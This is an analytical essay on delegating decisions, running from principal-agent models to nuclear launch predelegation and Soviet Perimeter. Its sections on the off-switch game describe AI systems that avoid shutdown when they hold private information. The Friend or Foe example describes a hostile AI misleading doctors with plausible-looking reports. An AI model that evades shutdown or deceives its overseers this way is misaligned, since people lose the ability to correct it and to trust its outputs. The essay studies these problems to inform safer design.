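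An agent who decides freely overshoots by *b* every time, so the principal loses *b*². A principal who decides without the agent does best by choosing 0.5, and on average loses the variance of the state, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. Letting the agent decide freely is therefore better if *b* is below about 0.29.

An agent with damaged sensors doesn't see the state exactly. Let *v* be the agent's remaining uncertainty, meaning the variance of the state after the agent has used everything it knows, and let *w* be the principal's. The agent chooses its best estimate plus *b*, so the principal's loss is (*b* + *e*)², where *e* is the error in the estimate. These errors average zero, which leaves an expected loss of *b*² + *v*. Delegation is better if

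*b*² + *v* < *w*

With a preference gap of 0.2, *b*² is 0.04, and the best choice depends on who has lost information.

| What each side knows | Loss if the principal decides | Loss if the agent decides | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal knows only the range, agent sees the state exactly | 0.083 | 0.040 | Delegate |
| Principal knows only the range, agent's sensors leave uncertainty of 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.090 | Keep |
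| Principal has good information (0.03), agent sees the state exactly | 0.030 | 0.040 | Keep |
| The same principal after communications fail, agent sees the state exactly | 0.083 | 0.040 | Delegate |
| Both know only the range | 0.083 | 0.123 | Keep |

Degraded information is a reason to delegate when it affects the principal and a reason not to when it affects the agent. When both rely on the same faulty feed, the agent knows nothing the principal doesn't, so delegating only lets the agent's different preferences skew the decision. A principal who loses contact with the agent can keep the decision only by having left a standing order, which the agent must follow regardless of what it observes.

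These figures assume that the agent knows how good its sensors are. If it doesn't know they have degraded, the loss can be much larger. An agent reduces its remaining uncertainty to 0.05 by pulling each noisy reading towards the average. The raw readings have an error variance of about 0.125. Software tuned on clean data would use them without this adjustment, and the principal would lose 0.125 + 0.04 = 0.165, about twice the loss from deciding blind.

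If predelegated authority takes effect when contact is lost, the agent has to judge whether contact has been lost, and an agent who wants to act has a reason to conclude that it has. An enemy can also shift authority from the principal to the agent by jamming the radio link between them.

The principal can also delegate with a limit. In Holmström's model the best rule lets the agent choose any action up to 1 − *b*. With a gap of *b* = 0.2, the agent chooses its preferred action until the state reaches 0.6, and above that it must choose 0.8. The cap reduces the principal's expected loss from 0.040 to about 0.029, and it makes some delegation worthwhile for any gap below 0.5. A military version might let a local commander raise the alert and disperse aircraft, but not fire.

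### Irreversible actions

Squared loss suits decisions that come in degrees, such as how many aircraft to put on alert. But a launch either happens or doesn't, and a wrong one does far more harm than a slight overreaction. For such a decision, a preference gap is more naturally described as a disagreement about the threshold for acting.

Suppose the principal considers a false launch 100 times as bad as ignoring a real attack, and so would launch only if the probability of attack were above 99.0%. The agent, which might be a captain who fears losing the boat or a program whose designers misjudged the ratio, treats a false launch as only 10 times as bad and launches above 90.9%. They disagree only when the probability is between these thresholds, where the agent launches against the principal's wishes. If the harm of ignoring a real attack is 1, then at a probability of 95% the principal's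 expected harm is 5 from launching and 0.95 from holding, so the agent's decision to launch adds about 4.

In the squared-loss model, the preference gap and the agent's uncertainty simply add up, but here the effect of the gap depends on how good the agent's information is. If the information is excellent, nearly every warning has a probability close to 0 or 1, and the disagreement hardly ever matters. As information degrades, more warnings fall into the disputed band. If it degrades so far that no warning can justify a probability above 90.9%, the gap stops mattering again, provided that the agent recognises how poor its information is. An agent that still assigns a probability of 95% to a warning from a broken sensor will launch. Delegating a launch is therefore most dangerous when the sensors are somewhat degraded or when the agent overrates them. These calculations leave out any deterrent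 value in committing to automatic retaliation.

### Choosing the agent and the limits

The ally principle is that a principal does better by appointing an agent whose aims are closer to its own, and should give such an agent more discretion. Both claims are true in Holmström's model. Anesi and Seidmann tested them in a version with a small number of equally likely states, which is closer to a warning display that can show only "no threat", "unclear" or "attack". The claim about appointments still held, but the claim about discretion failed for small changes in the gap between the principal's and the agent's preferences.

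Under their formulas, with four states at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, a principal whose agent has a gap of 0.40 should permit the actions 0.20, 0.60 and 0.87. If the gap is 0.45, the best set is 0.23, 0.68 and 0.89, so the less trustworthy agent gets just as many options and each is stronger. This happens because, in the lower states, the best rule leaves the agent indifferent between the action it takes and the next one up. A slightly more biased agent would switch to the higher action, so the principal has to raise the permitted actions slightly to prevent that. The principal drops an option only when the gap grows by more, and at 0.55 the best set is 0.325 and 0.775. With squared loss, the concession does the principal little harm. It would be a bad rule if the strongest option were a launch, because a more aggressive commander would be a reason to remove that option.

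The set also leaves out intermediate actions on purpose. Anesi and Seidmann compare this to a judge who tells jurors that they may convict on a lesser charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence. Without this instruction, jurors unsure about murder might compromise on manslaughter.

The uncertainty principle holds that delegation becomes more valuable as the situation becomes less predictable. A principal who gives the agent full discretion loses *b*² however widely the state varies, while a principal who decides alone loses more as the variation grows. The principle also holds in Holmström's model when the range of states widens equally in both directions. But it assumes that the agent can still observe the state. A crisis that makes events harder to predict may also bring jamming, deception and damaged sensors. If the agent's uncertainty rises as much as the principal's,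 delegation becomes no more attractive.

Anesi and Seidmann also report an exception that appears to be a mistake. They claim that, in a three-state model, moving probability from the middle state to the two extremes makes delegation less valuable if the middle state is likely enough. But delegation is worth nothing when the middle state is certain, and it can never be worth less than nothing because the principal can decline to delegate. Its value therefore can't fall as the extremes first become possible. In a revised version of the paper, Anesi and Seidmann (2011) no longer mention the uncertainty principle in the abstract.

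An agent who sees less can even be better for the principal. In the example with four states and a gap of 0.40, the principal's average loss is 0.042 with a fully informed agent and the best set of options. The loss falls to 0.033 with an agent who can't tell the two lowest states apart and may choose only 0.27 or 0.87. The fully informed agent would use its knowledge to push the action upward in the second state, which the other agent can't do. This is an argument for controlling what an agent sees, but it doesn't make sensor faults harmless, because the principal in the example knows exactly which states the agent can't tell apart and has chosen the options to fit.

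### Advice, approval and urgency

A principal who wants to use an agent's knowledge can also ask for advice and then decide. The economist Wouter Dessein compared this arrangement with delegation in 2002 and found that delegation is better unless the preference gap is large relative to the principal's uncertainty, because an agent who wants a stronger response will exaggerate, and the principal knows it. With a gap of 0.2 in the standard model, the agent can credibly communicate only whether the state is above or below 0.1. The principal responds with 0.55 or 0.05 and loses about 0.061 on average, compared with 0.040 under full delegation.

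This argument applies to captains, and to any AI system that pursues aims of its own. It is weak for an ordinary classifier, which has no interests that would lead it to exaggerate. An officer can use its report without giving it authority to decide, so the case for letting it act has to rest on speed or lost communications.

A principal who never delegates may still not be the one who effectively decides. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a superior and a subordinate who each try to find out which of several projects is best. If the superior succeeds, the superior chooses. If only the subordinate succeeds, the superior approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because choosing blindly would probably be worse. Approval is the superior's best available choice as long as the subordinate's favourite project is good for the superior on average. If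 the superior finds out 20% of the time and the subordinate 90% of the time, the subordinate effectively decides in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases, without any formal authority.

When time is short, a superior can rationally approve a worse adviser's proposals without checking them. Aghion and Tirole consider a product with a limited time on the market, where every moment the superior spends checking a proposal costs sales. Suppose checking would reveal the best project at a rate of 10% a minute. With 20 minutes of sales left, the superior should approve without checking only if the subordinate's proposals bring at least two-thirds of the best possible profit on average. With five minutes left, one-third is enough. In a launch decision, by contrast, waiting does little harm until the deadline, so a careful officer would use all the available minutes. But an officer who has learned nothing by then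 is in the same position as the uninformed superior.

In this model, uninformed subordinates do no harm because some projects are so bad that a subordinate who knows nothing admits it and recommends doing nothing. A program with a faulty sensor may be just as uninformed and still recommend an attack, so the model's reason for approving recommendations no longer holds. Other parts of the theory apply only to people. Subordinates who expect to be overruled make less effort to gather information. If their aims are very different from their superior's, they may also withhold information that would help the superior check the proposal. Software doesn't work harder because its operators trust it, so delegating to it lacks one of the main benefits of delegating to people.

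Aghion and Tirole also describe "contingent delegation", in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can reverse the action later, though reversing it does some damage. The superior intervenes only when the subordinate's choice does more damage than the reversal would. This is similar to letting a machine act unless someone vetoes the action, which can work well for moving a ship or jamming a radar. Once a missile is in flight, reversal may be impossible, and contingent delegation then becomes full delegation. Aghion and Tirole suggest keeping formal authority if the subordinate could sometimes impose very bad decisions.

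### Delegating without reliable probabilities

All of these results depend on how likely each state is, and nobody has a reliable figure for the chance of a nuclear attack. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks what a principal should do when it knows which states are possible but not how likely they are. The paper uses the standard model with squared loss and evaluates each rule by its worst case, the highest expected loss it could produce in any state.

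Under this criterion, the best fixed rule is full delegation if *b* is at most one half and no delegation if it is more. If a rule lets the agent's information affect the action at all, in some state the agent overshoots by at least *b*, and the principal loses at least *b*². If the rule ignores the agent, the best action is 0.5, and the worst-case loss is 1/4, at either end of the scale. The cap that helped in Holmström's model doesn't reduce the worst-case loss.

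A randomised rule does better. When the gap is exactly one half, both fixed rules have a worst-case loss of 1/4. Suppose instead that the principal imposes an action of 1/4 with probability 1/3, and lets the agent choose anything from 1/2 to 1 with probability 2/3. The imposed action works better in low states and the agent's choice works better in high ones, so combining them reduces the worst-case expected loss to 3/16.

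The best possible rule reduces it further, to about 0.166. This rule always allows a default action (about 0.41 in this example) and forbids the gap between the default and about 0.59. Sometimes it also allows an interval of stronger actions beyond the gap, with a randomly drawn floor and ceiling. In the lowest state, the agent wants 0.5 and would take 0.45 if the rule allowed it. Because 0.59 is as far above the agent's ideal as the default is below, the agent stays at the default. It crosses the gap only if the state is high enough to make the bigger step worthwhile, so the principal can infer something about the state from its willingness to cross.

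He and colleagues show that the principal doesn't need to know the agent's preference gap exactly, because a rule designed for the largest plausible gap is still optimal. How much the lottery helps depends heavily on the size of that gap. At one half, it reduces the worst-case loss by a third. At 0.2, the loss falls only from 0.0400 to 0.0393, so a principal with a fairly loyal agent might as well delegate fully.

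For warning systems, the result suggests a routine posture as the default, no authority for small escalations, and limited authority for larger steps that a local commander would want only on strong evidence. This resembles a high evidence threshold, except that the principal doesn't have to measure the evidence. A commander who is merely eager will keep the routine posture, because the only alternative is a larger step than the commander wants. But the model assumes that the agent sees the state perfectly. An agent with a false reading of a massive attack would escalate with complete confidence, however large the smallest permitted step. If the agent's errors had a variance of 0.05 in every state, full discretion would lose *b*² + 0.05, and a fixed decision would do better once the preference gap *b* passed about 0.45, compared with 0.5 without errors. If an enemy is choosing the errors,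 nobody can put a limit on them.

The worst-case criterion is also dangerous for launch decisions. The hypothetical sensor detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of quiet periods. If ignoring an attack has a loss of 1 and a false launch has a loss of 100, launching on every alarm has an expected loss of 0.01 during an attack and 0.1 otherwise. Never launching has a loss of 1 during an attack. The worst-case criterion therefore strongly favors launching on every alarm, which would cause about ten false launches annually with 10,000 assessments a year. The criterion fails because it ignores the well-known fact that attacks are extremely rare. A government that can't say whether the chance is one in a million or one in ten thousand should still take into account that it is small. He and colleagues point out that in related models, where the principal knows the average state,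 the best rule is again an interval without a gap.

### AI systems with uncertain aims

The classic models assume that principals know how far the agent's aims differ from their own. With an AI system, the principal may be unsure of both its aims and its accuracy. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, weigh how accurate the system's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its reach, meaning which decisions and options it can access.

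Herrmann and colleagues distinguish delegating every possible decision from delegating decisions of a particular kind. When the principal and the system share the same values, delegating everything is rational only under a condition called total trust, a result from earlier work by Dorst and others. A principal totally trusts a system if, for any quantity and any level, learning that the system expects at least that level leads the principal to expect at least that level too. For example, on learning that the system puts the chance of an attack at 90% or more, the principal must also put it at 90% or more. A single known weakness rules out total trust. An officer who suspects that one software fault can trigger both sensors can't totally trust a system that treats them as independent. When values differ as well, Herrmann and colleagues prove that delegating everything requires near-perfect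 alignment.

Delegating one kind of decision is much less demanding, as one of the paper's examples shows. Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, or leave it and get nothing. Bob learns one value the box doesn't contain before deciding for her, but his payoff from opening it is equally likely to be Alice's plus 4 or Alice's minus 3. If Alice always opens the box, she earns 2.00 on average. If Bob shared her payoffs, his extra information would raise that to 2.33. With his actual payoffs, she earns 1.92 by delegating, so she should decide for herself. (The paper's tally omits two of Bob's gains, but correcting it doesn't change the choice.) If Bob's information failed and he knew only what Alice knows, delegating would earn her 1.00. His misaligned aims lower her average payoff by 0.42 when he is well informed and by 1.00 when he isn't.

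Reach can matter more than either accuracy or values. In another example, Bob has the same beliefs and values as Alice but can open two more boxes, both profitable, so she should delegate to him. Herrmann and colleagues note that reach can also make things much worse. A system that can respond within seconds has options that no person has time to use, and some may be irreversible. They suggest that a principal could learn by trial and error when to delegate, but add that this becomes less useful as the stakes rise. Trial and error is useless for nuclear launch because the first error would be catastrophic.

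*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a designer who doesn't know whether an AI system is trying to help or to do harm, and whose only protection is to limit the information the AI gets. In the paper's example, 40% of patients need a risky treatment, and doctors give the AI data on a new attribute that 60% of patients have. The patients who need treatment are exactly the ones without the attribute, but a hostile AI can report that two-thirds of patients with it need treatment and that nobody else does. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the overall rate the doctors already know. They then treat the patients with the attribute, none of whom need treatment, and leave the others untreated.

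The doctors can limit the damage by giving the AI only attributes that mark small groups. If 30% of patients need treatment and the attribute marks 10% of patients, a hostile AI can cause at most 10% to be treated unnecessarily. To get the other 90% treated, it would have to report that at least half of them need treatment. That would be 45% of all patients, and the doctors know that only 30% need it. The restriction also limits the good a helpful AI can do, because it can identify at most 10% of all patients as needing treatment.

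When a needless treatment is as bad as a correct one is good, and fewer than a third of patients need it, the best policy is to trust the AI fully if it is more likely to be friendly than hostile, and not at all otherwise. If a wrong action does 100 times as much harm as a right one does good, as it might in a launch decision, the same calculation favours trust only if the chance that the AI is hostile is below about 1%. A friendly AI that receives falsified data can do as much harm as a hostile one, so the chance that an enemy has deceived the AI also counts toward that 1%.

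Limiting an AI's influence to a small share of cases works well when each error does little harm, as in medicine, but offers little protection when a single error is a disaster. At 10,000 assessments a year, a limit of one case in 10,000 still allows one wrongful launch each year. The consistency check also depends on a reliable record of how many cases call for action, and for nuclear attack the relevant record contains no attacks. For irreversible actions, limiting which steps the AI can influence makes more sense than limiting how many cases it can influence.

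### The off switch

Other research examines when an AI system would choose to leave a decision to a human. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot whose objective is to satisfy a human's preferences, but which is uncertain what those preferences are. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off.

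Suppose a robot estimates a 90% chance that its plan is worth 10 to the human and a 10% chance that it is worth −50. Acting at once is worth 9 − 5 = 4 on average. If the human knows the plan's true value and chooses sensibly, waiting for the human's decision is worth 9, because the human blocks the plan whenever it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, waiting for a rational human is never worse than acting, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the plan is good or bad.

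The case for waiting weakens when the human makes mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *q*, waiting is worth 9 − 14*q*, and the robot should still wait if the human errs less than about 36% of the time. A more confident robot should tolerate less human error. If it thinks the chance of a bad outcome is only 1%, it should wait only if the human errs less than about 5% of the time, and if it is completely certain, only if the human never errs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the human is imperfectly rational, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it has some uncertainty.

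Degraded information is a problem for both sides of this argument. A machine that fills in missing data and reports high confidence has lost the uncertainty that would make it wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' basic game assumes that the human knows what the plan is worth, but an officer looking at an alarm doesn't know whether the attack is real. They also model a human who errs mainly when little is at stake, but in a false warning the officer errs because the evidence is bad, however much is at stake.

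*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops that assumption, and the reassuring result no longer holds. Even a machine that helps a perfectly rational human will sometimes avoid shutdown if it knows things the human doesn't. For example, suppose a plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −14, and only the machine can tell which. The human would always block it, because its average value is −2. The human does best if the machine acts without asking when the plan is good and stands down otherwise, which is worth 5 on average. Letting them exchange a limited amount of information sometimes makes the machine defer less.

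That arrangement depends on the machine's private information being right. If its reading is wrong 1% of the time, letting it act without asking is worse than always requiring approval once the harm from a wrong action is about 100 times the benefit of a right one. For a launch, where the ratio may be far higher, a machine that knows more than the officer should still have to ask, even though the officer will sometimes refuse when the machine is right.

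## Historical documents: delegated authority to launch nuclear weapons

Since the 1950s, nuclear-armed governments have had to decide whether anyone besides the national leader should be able to fire the weapons. Some of their orders and memoranda are now public, most of them American. The leaders who wrote them worried about who would still have good information in an attack and how far to trust that person, the same factors studied in the delegation models.

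Peter Feaver's *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* (1992) classifies nuclear arrangements by whether they put more weight on weapons always firing when ordered or never firing without authorization. Delegative control favours "always" by giving lower commanders the weapons and everything they need to fire them, so the force can retaliate even if an attack kills the leaders. Assertive control favours "never". Leaders keep the codes, or store warheads apart from missiles, so that nobody can fire without their approval. If communications fail in a war, a delegative force will probably fire and an assertive force probably won't.

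Feaver expected stable civil-military relations and time pressure to push a state towards delegation. Relations are stable when the army is strong and fairly independent but stays out of politics. Time pressure is high when a state could lose its weapons or leaders in the first minutes of a war and so can't wait for orders. He expected a history of coups, or having time to spare, to push a state towards assertive control. He reasoned from general principles because there were few reliable data on new nuclear states.

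Arceneaux (2015), in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, compared these predictions with India and Pakistan and found the opposite of the first. India has had no coup attempt since independence in 1947, yet its civilians keep the warheads apart from the delivery vehicles, and arming a weapon takes two codes entered together. Pakistan's army has often ruled the country, yet it reportedly gives field commanders launch authority in a crisis. Arceneaux argues that an army that intervenes in politics can also obtain the nuclear procedures it prefers. Two countries are too few to establish a general rule, and the classification of Pakistan is open to dispute. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, describes Pakistan's peacetime control as highly assertive and expects it to loosen abruptly if India mobilises.

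Narang argues more broadly that every state must let someone lower in the chain of command fire at some stage, so the question is when. *Beyond the Rubicon* (Arceneaux 2019) adopts the same idea and adds a "conditional" type between Feaver's two types. The examples in the table are Narang's judgments, based on public sources.

| Type of control | When commanders gain the ability to fire | Main danger | Examples |
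|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative | In peacetime | Accident or unauthorised use | United States in the Cold War, British submarines |
| Conditional | Early in a crisis | Unintended escalation | Pakistan, North Korea |
| Assertive | Late in a crisis, or after a nuclear attack | An attack that kills the leaders or cuts them off | China |

Both scholars classify states by who is able to fire nuclear weapons rather than who has the right to. A submarine crew that carries everything it needs for a launch has real authority over its missiles, regardless of who has formal authority under the rules.

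### Eisenhower's instructions

Formal authority over American nuclear weapons belongs to the president, but for much of the Cold War a few generals and admirals secretly held conditional authority to use them. General Curtis LeMay, who led Strategic Air Command, the US bomber and later missile force, argued in 1950 that senior officers must be able to act if a surprise attack destroyed Washington. President Dwight Eisenhower allowed the use of nuclear weapons for air defence in 1956 and approved a broader authorisation on May 22, 1957. Officials then spent more than two years turning it into instructions, which he approved in late 1959.

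The instructions applied when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit a specific decision" by the president or a successor (Feaver and Geers, *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*). A commander's authority depended on the target. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that obtained the documents, commanders could attack incoming bombers, or submarines about to launch missiles, without consulting anyone. In other cases they had to "make every effort" to reach the president first, as far as the survival of their command allowed. If Soviet forces attacked US troops overseas, and either the president was out of reach or a catastrophic defeat was imminent, a commander could use nuclear weapons against the attackers but not against Soviet territory. The head of Strategic Air Command could order a strike on the Soviet Union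 only if Soviet strategic forces had attacked the United States and he could not reach the president.

Burr (2001) points out in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* that the US commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first in response to a non-nuclear attack on American troops, for example if Warsaw Pact armies had overrun them in West Germany with tanks. This authority ended when contact with the president resumed.

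In delegation theory, handing over a decision makes sense when the agent still has information that the principal has lost. Eisenhower required both conditions for a delegated strike on Soviet territory. The president had to be out of reach, and the commander had to know "in fact" that a nuclear attack on the continental United States had occurred. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* covers an attack that the commander has authenticated by procedures the president had approved. In a parallel order, the Joint Chiefs told the Atlantic commander to alert his bomber crews that they might be recalled before they reached their targets. Unlike missiles, bombers could turn back if the warning proved false. The released text does not include the authentication procedure, so readers cannot judge how well it would have worked with damaged sensors and radio links.

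### Fears of misuse

Eisenhower edited the instructions himself to keep anyone from assuming the authority "through accident or misinformation". At a meeting in June 1958 he said that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. He also opposed passing the authority further down without specific presidential approval. Yet Admiral Harry Felt, who led US forces in the Pacific, reportedly passed it to the next level of command. Radio contact between his headquarters in Hawaii and Washington reportedly failed for part of every day, which met one of the conditions for using the authority even in peacetime.

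Another concern was the gap between the commanders' preferences and the president's. In 1957 LeMay told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. Nothing in the published instructions permits a first strike on Soviet airfields. LeMay's threshold for acting was evidently lower than Eisenhower's.

The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) traces what happened next. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, a White House aide, warned President Kennedy that a commander facing a substantial Russian military action might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative" if he couldn't reach the president. Kennedy left the instructions in force, including during the Berlin and Cuban missile crises. In January 1963 Defense Secretary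 Robert McNamara worried that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and concluded that only the president should decide on a response. The launch McNamara feared would be an accident, because the commander would have valid authority but wrong information. The one Bundy feared is harder to classify, since a commander who exceeded the instructions could have claimed that they covered him. McNamara still recommended updated instructions in March 1964, and President Johnson approved them. During that year's election campaign Johnson denied that any such authority existed.

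Burr (2012) published notes of a White House meeting on October 14, 1968, about the standing orders, code-named Furtherance. The most serious flaw officials recorded was that the orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. This applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and even if only one of the two countries was responsible. "This was dangerous," said Walt Rostow, the national security adviser. The new version let commanders limit the response, aim it at the right country and answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. The old orders, written in peacetime, had fixed the size and targets of the response before anyone knew what had happened, and it took years for a president to change them.

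The record after 1968 is thin. Feaver and Geers cite a report that the government planned in 1976 to revoke some or all of the authority, while Blair's research indicates that predelegation continued until at least the late 1980s. When the Los Angeles Times asked about predelegation in 1998, the White House would not comment, but other sources said some elements still existed. There is no public record of whether any remain today.

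### Coded locks

A permissive action link, or PAL, is an electronic lock inside a warhead that blocks the firing sequence until someone enters the right code. Some versions destroy critical parts of the weapon if someone tampers with the lock or repeatedly enters the wrong code. A related device blocks the launch instead of the detonation.

Narang notes that until the 1960s, US short-range nuclear weapons in Europe had few such controls. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists a June 1962 presidential memorandum on locks for nuclear weapons in NATO, another from March 1963 that gave the project the highest national priority, and an August 1963 paper on a lock for the Minuteman missile. The United States later tried and failed to share the technology with Moscow.

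Locks move real authority from whoever holds the weapon to whoever holds the code. They protect well against thieves and rogue lieutenants, although Narang stresses that they only delay someone who has the weapon and enough time.

Codes that must come from Washington also conflict with predelegation. A commander who is cut off can't wait for a code, so he must already have everything needed to give a valid order. Feaver and Geers conclude that he must be able to make an unauthorised launch look authorised to everyone below him. Predelegation therefore depends on the integrity of a few senior officers. Feaver and Geers still think it better than the alternatives, because presidential succession could be too slow in a nuclear attack, and passing command automatically down the military hierarchy might create several "presidents" as communications failed and recovered. Feaver and Geers think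 the case for predelegation is strongest for defensive weapons, which are useful only for a short time and would explode mainly over North America.

### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

Soviet leaders feared that a small number of American missiles could kill them before they gave an order, but Blair (2014) says they rejected predelegation because it clashed with a political culture of central control. Instead, they built deep command bunkers, adopted launch on warning and developed a partly automated retaliation system called Perimeter, which Western writers call Dead Hand. Valery Yarynich, one of its developers, described to *Wired* how it works, except for the last step, which comes from other accounts.

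1. A senior official switches the system on in a crisis. Until then it is mostly dormant.
2. The system monitors seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs that a nuclear weapon has exploded on Soviet soil.
3. If it finds such signs, it checks its communication links to the General Staff, the military high command. If a link still works and some time passes without further signs of attack, probably 15 minutes to an hour, it assumes that someone who can order retaliation is alive, and shuts down.
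4. If the links are dead, it transfers launch authority to the officers on duty in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. If the officers decide to launch, they fire small command rockets, which fly across the country and radio launch orders to the remaining missiles.

The command rocket is the best-documented part. According to *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009), a missile took off from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia on November 13, 1984, and transmitted a launch order to an intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo about 40 minutes after the first takeoff. Western satellites detected the launches, but nobody gave them much attention. The United States had a similar rocket for broadcasting orders (The War Zone, *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger*).

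Evidence about the sensors and the transfer of authority comes largely from interviews with former Soviet officials, who contradict one another. In 1992 Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said Russia had a system that would launch all its missiles automatically if sensors detected light, radioactivity and pressure, even if every leader were dead. The same year General Andrian Danilevich said planners had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. Vitaly Katayev, an adviser on arms policy to the Communist Party's Central Committee, said in 1993 that Dead Hand had been operational by the early 1980s but needed someone to activate it. Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of a leading missile institute, said the military had rejected the automatic version on the advice of Korobushin himself.

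Some of the confusion may come from the word "automatic". In 1993 Blair said that Russia could fire many of its missiles automatically after the command rockets transmitted the order. That would automate the launch but leave the decision to the people in the bunker. Korobushin's account goes further and can't be reconciled with Surikov's. Later researchers, including Pavel Podvig and David Hoffman, concluded that a launch needed a human decision, and this is now the better-supported view.

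Even so, the duty officers might have had little real authority. Sealed in a bunker, they would probably know little more than that the machine had detected a nuclear explosion and that nobody at headquarters was answering. Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, an extract from a book on AI and security, notes that the decision would fall to someone many ranks below a senior commander. The officers could still refuse or try another telephone line, which a fully automatic system would not do.

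It is also uncertain whether Perimeter still operates. The commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, said in 2011 that it did. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, warned that it might become ineffective after the United States left a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. Former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to it in an online threat in 2025. Russian officials have a reason to want adversaries to believe in the system, so their statements are weak evidence that it works.

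### Did Perimeter make a false launch less likely?

Yarynich argued that Perimeter protected the world from hasty Soviet leaders. He reasoned that a leader who received a doubtful warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that if the warning was true and the leader died, retaliation would still follow. American officials also knew that warnings could be unreliable. In 1979 William Odom of the White House staff opposed launching missiles on electronic warning because he thought the warning systems were not good enough (National Security Archive, 2019).

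The calculation for a delayed response supports Yarynich's argument. A leader who loses less by responding late should be surer of an attack before launching immediately. With the second sensor and equal losses assumed earlier, the threshold rises from about 90% when a late response is a tenth as bad as none to about 98% when it is a hundredth as bad. Perimeter also waits for a nuclear explosion, which is far stronger evidence of attack than a radar track. Radars and satellites have produced many false alarms, but no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident.

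The main objection is that Soviet leaders also adopted launch on warning, as Blair points out, so they could still have fired on a false alarm. Danilevich said that better early warning and readier missiles had made an automatic trigger unnecessary, which is the reverse of Yarynich's argument. Perimeter also adds a risk, because one accidental or terrorist nuclear explosion near Moscow could set off its sensors and cut its links to the General Staff, defeating two of its checks at once. Junior officers could then make the mistake that McNamara in 1963 feared a four-star general would make. The design probably lowers the risk of a mistaken launch if leaders use it as Yarynich intended, but there is no evidence that any Soviet leader ever relied on it in order to wait.

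### The arithmetic of unauthorised use

The risk of unauthorised use grows with the number of people who can fire. Suppose 1,000 people each have the practical power to launch, and each has an independent one-in-100,000 chance per year of misusing it. The chance of at least one misuse in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1000, or about 1%, and over 50 years it is about 39%. With only seven commanders, the annual chance would be about one in 14,000. Eisenhower's limit on numbers therefore mattered, and passing the authority further down undermined it.

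A two-person rule helps much more. If each of 1,000 launch teams needs two people to agree, and they never collude, the yearly chance that both misuse their power is one in 10 billion per team, or one in 10 million overall. But if one would-be misuser in a thousand could persuade, trick or force the other person to go along, the yearly risk becomes 1,000 × 2 × 0.00001 × 0.001, or one in 50,000, since either member of a team could start it. That is 200 times higher, although collusion would still be very rare.

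Unlike the 1,000 people, copies of one computer program share their flaws. Suppose 1,000 copies replace the people, and the only danger is a hidden flaw that has a one-in-100,000 chance per year of being triggered in all the copies at once.

| Who can launch | Yearly chance of at least one misuse | Likely scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people acting alone | About 1% | One launch point |
| 1,000 pairs who never collude | 1 in 10 million | One launch point |
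| 1,000 pairs, with rare collusion | 1 in 50,000 | One launch point |
| 1,000 copies of one program, alone or in pairs | 1 in 100,000 | All of them at once |

On these figures, the copies are less likely than 1,000 lone people to cause any misuse, but when they do, every launch point fires. Pairing them adds no protection, because the second copy would approve whatever the first one did. The figure of one in 100,000 is also much harder to defend for software, because an adversary who finds a forged input that works on one copy can use it on all of them, at a time of the adversary's choosing. Human crews are not fully independent either, since a forged order or a false report that the capital has been destroyed could reach many of them at once, but some might doubt it and others might have news from elsewhere.

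### A proposed American Dead Hand

In 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, published "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" in War on the Rocks. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) summarises their argument that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and military AI leave a US president too little time to respond to an attack. They thought an adversary might conclude that it could strike first and prevent retaliation. They suggested an AI system, with predetermined responses, that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces" faster than people can. Their other options included making US forces better able to survive a first strike, attacking pre-emptively on signs that an adversary was preparing to strike, and placing nuclear weapons near adversaries' borders to push them into arms control talks.

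Lowther and McGiffin's system would delegate far more than Perimeter does. They said it would choose a response based on its own assessment of the incoming threat, so it might not wait for a nuclear explosion. Perimeter waits for physical proof of attack and then, by most accounts, leaves the launch decision to a person. The American system would let a machine decide to launch on warning, so a false alarm could trigger a launch. Predetermined responses can also target the wrong country. Johnson's advisers found in 1968 that the old orders would have meant attacking China for something the Soviet Union had done.

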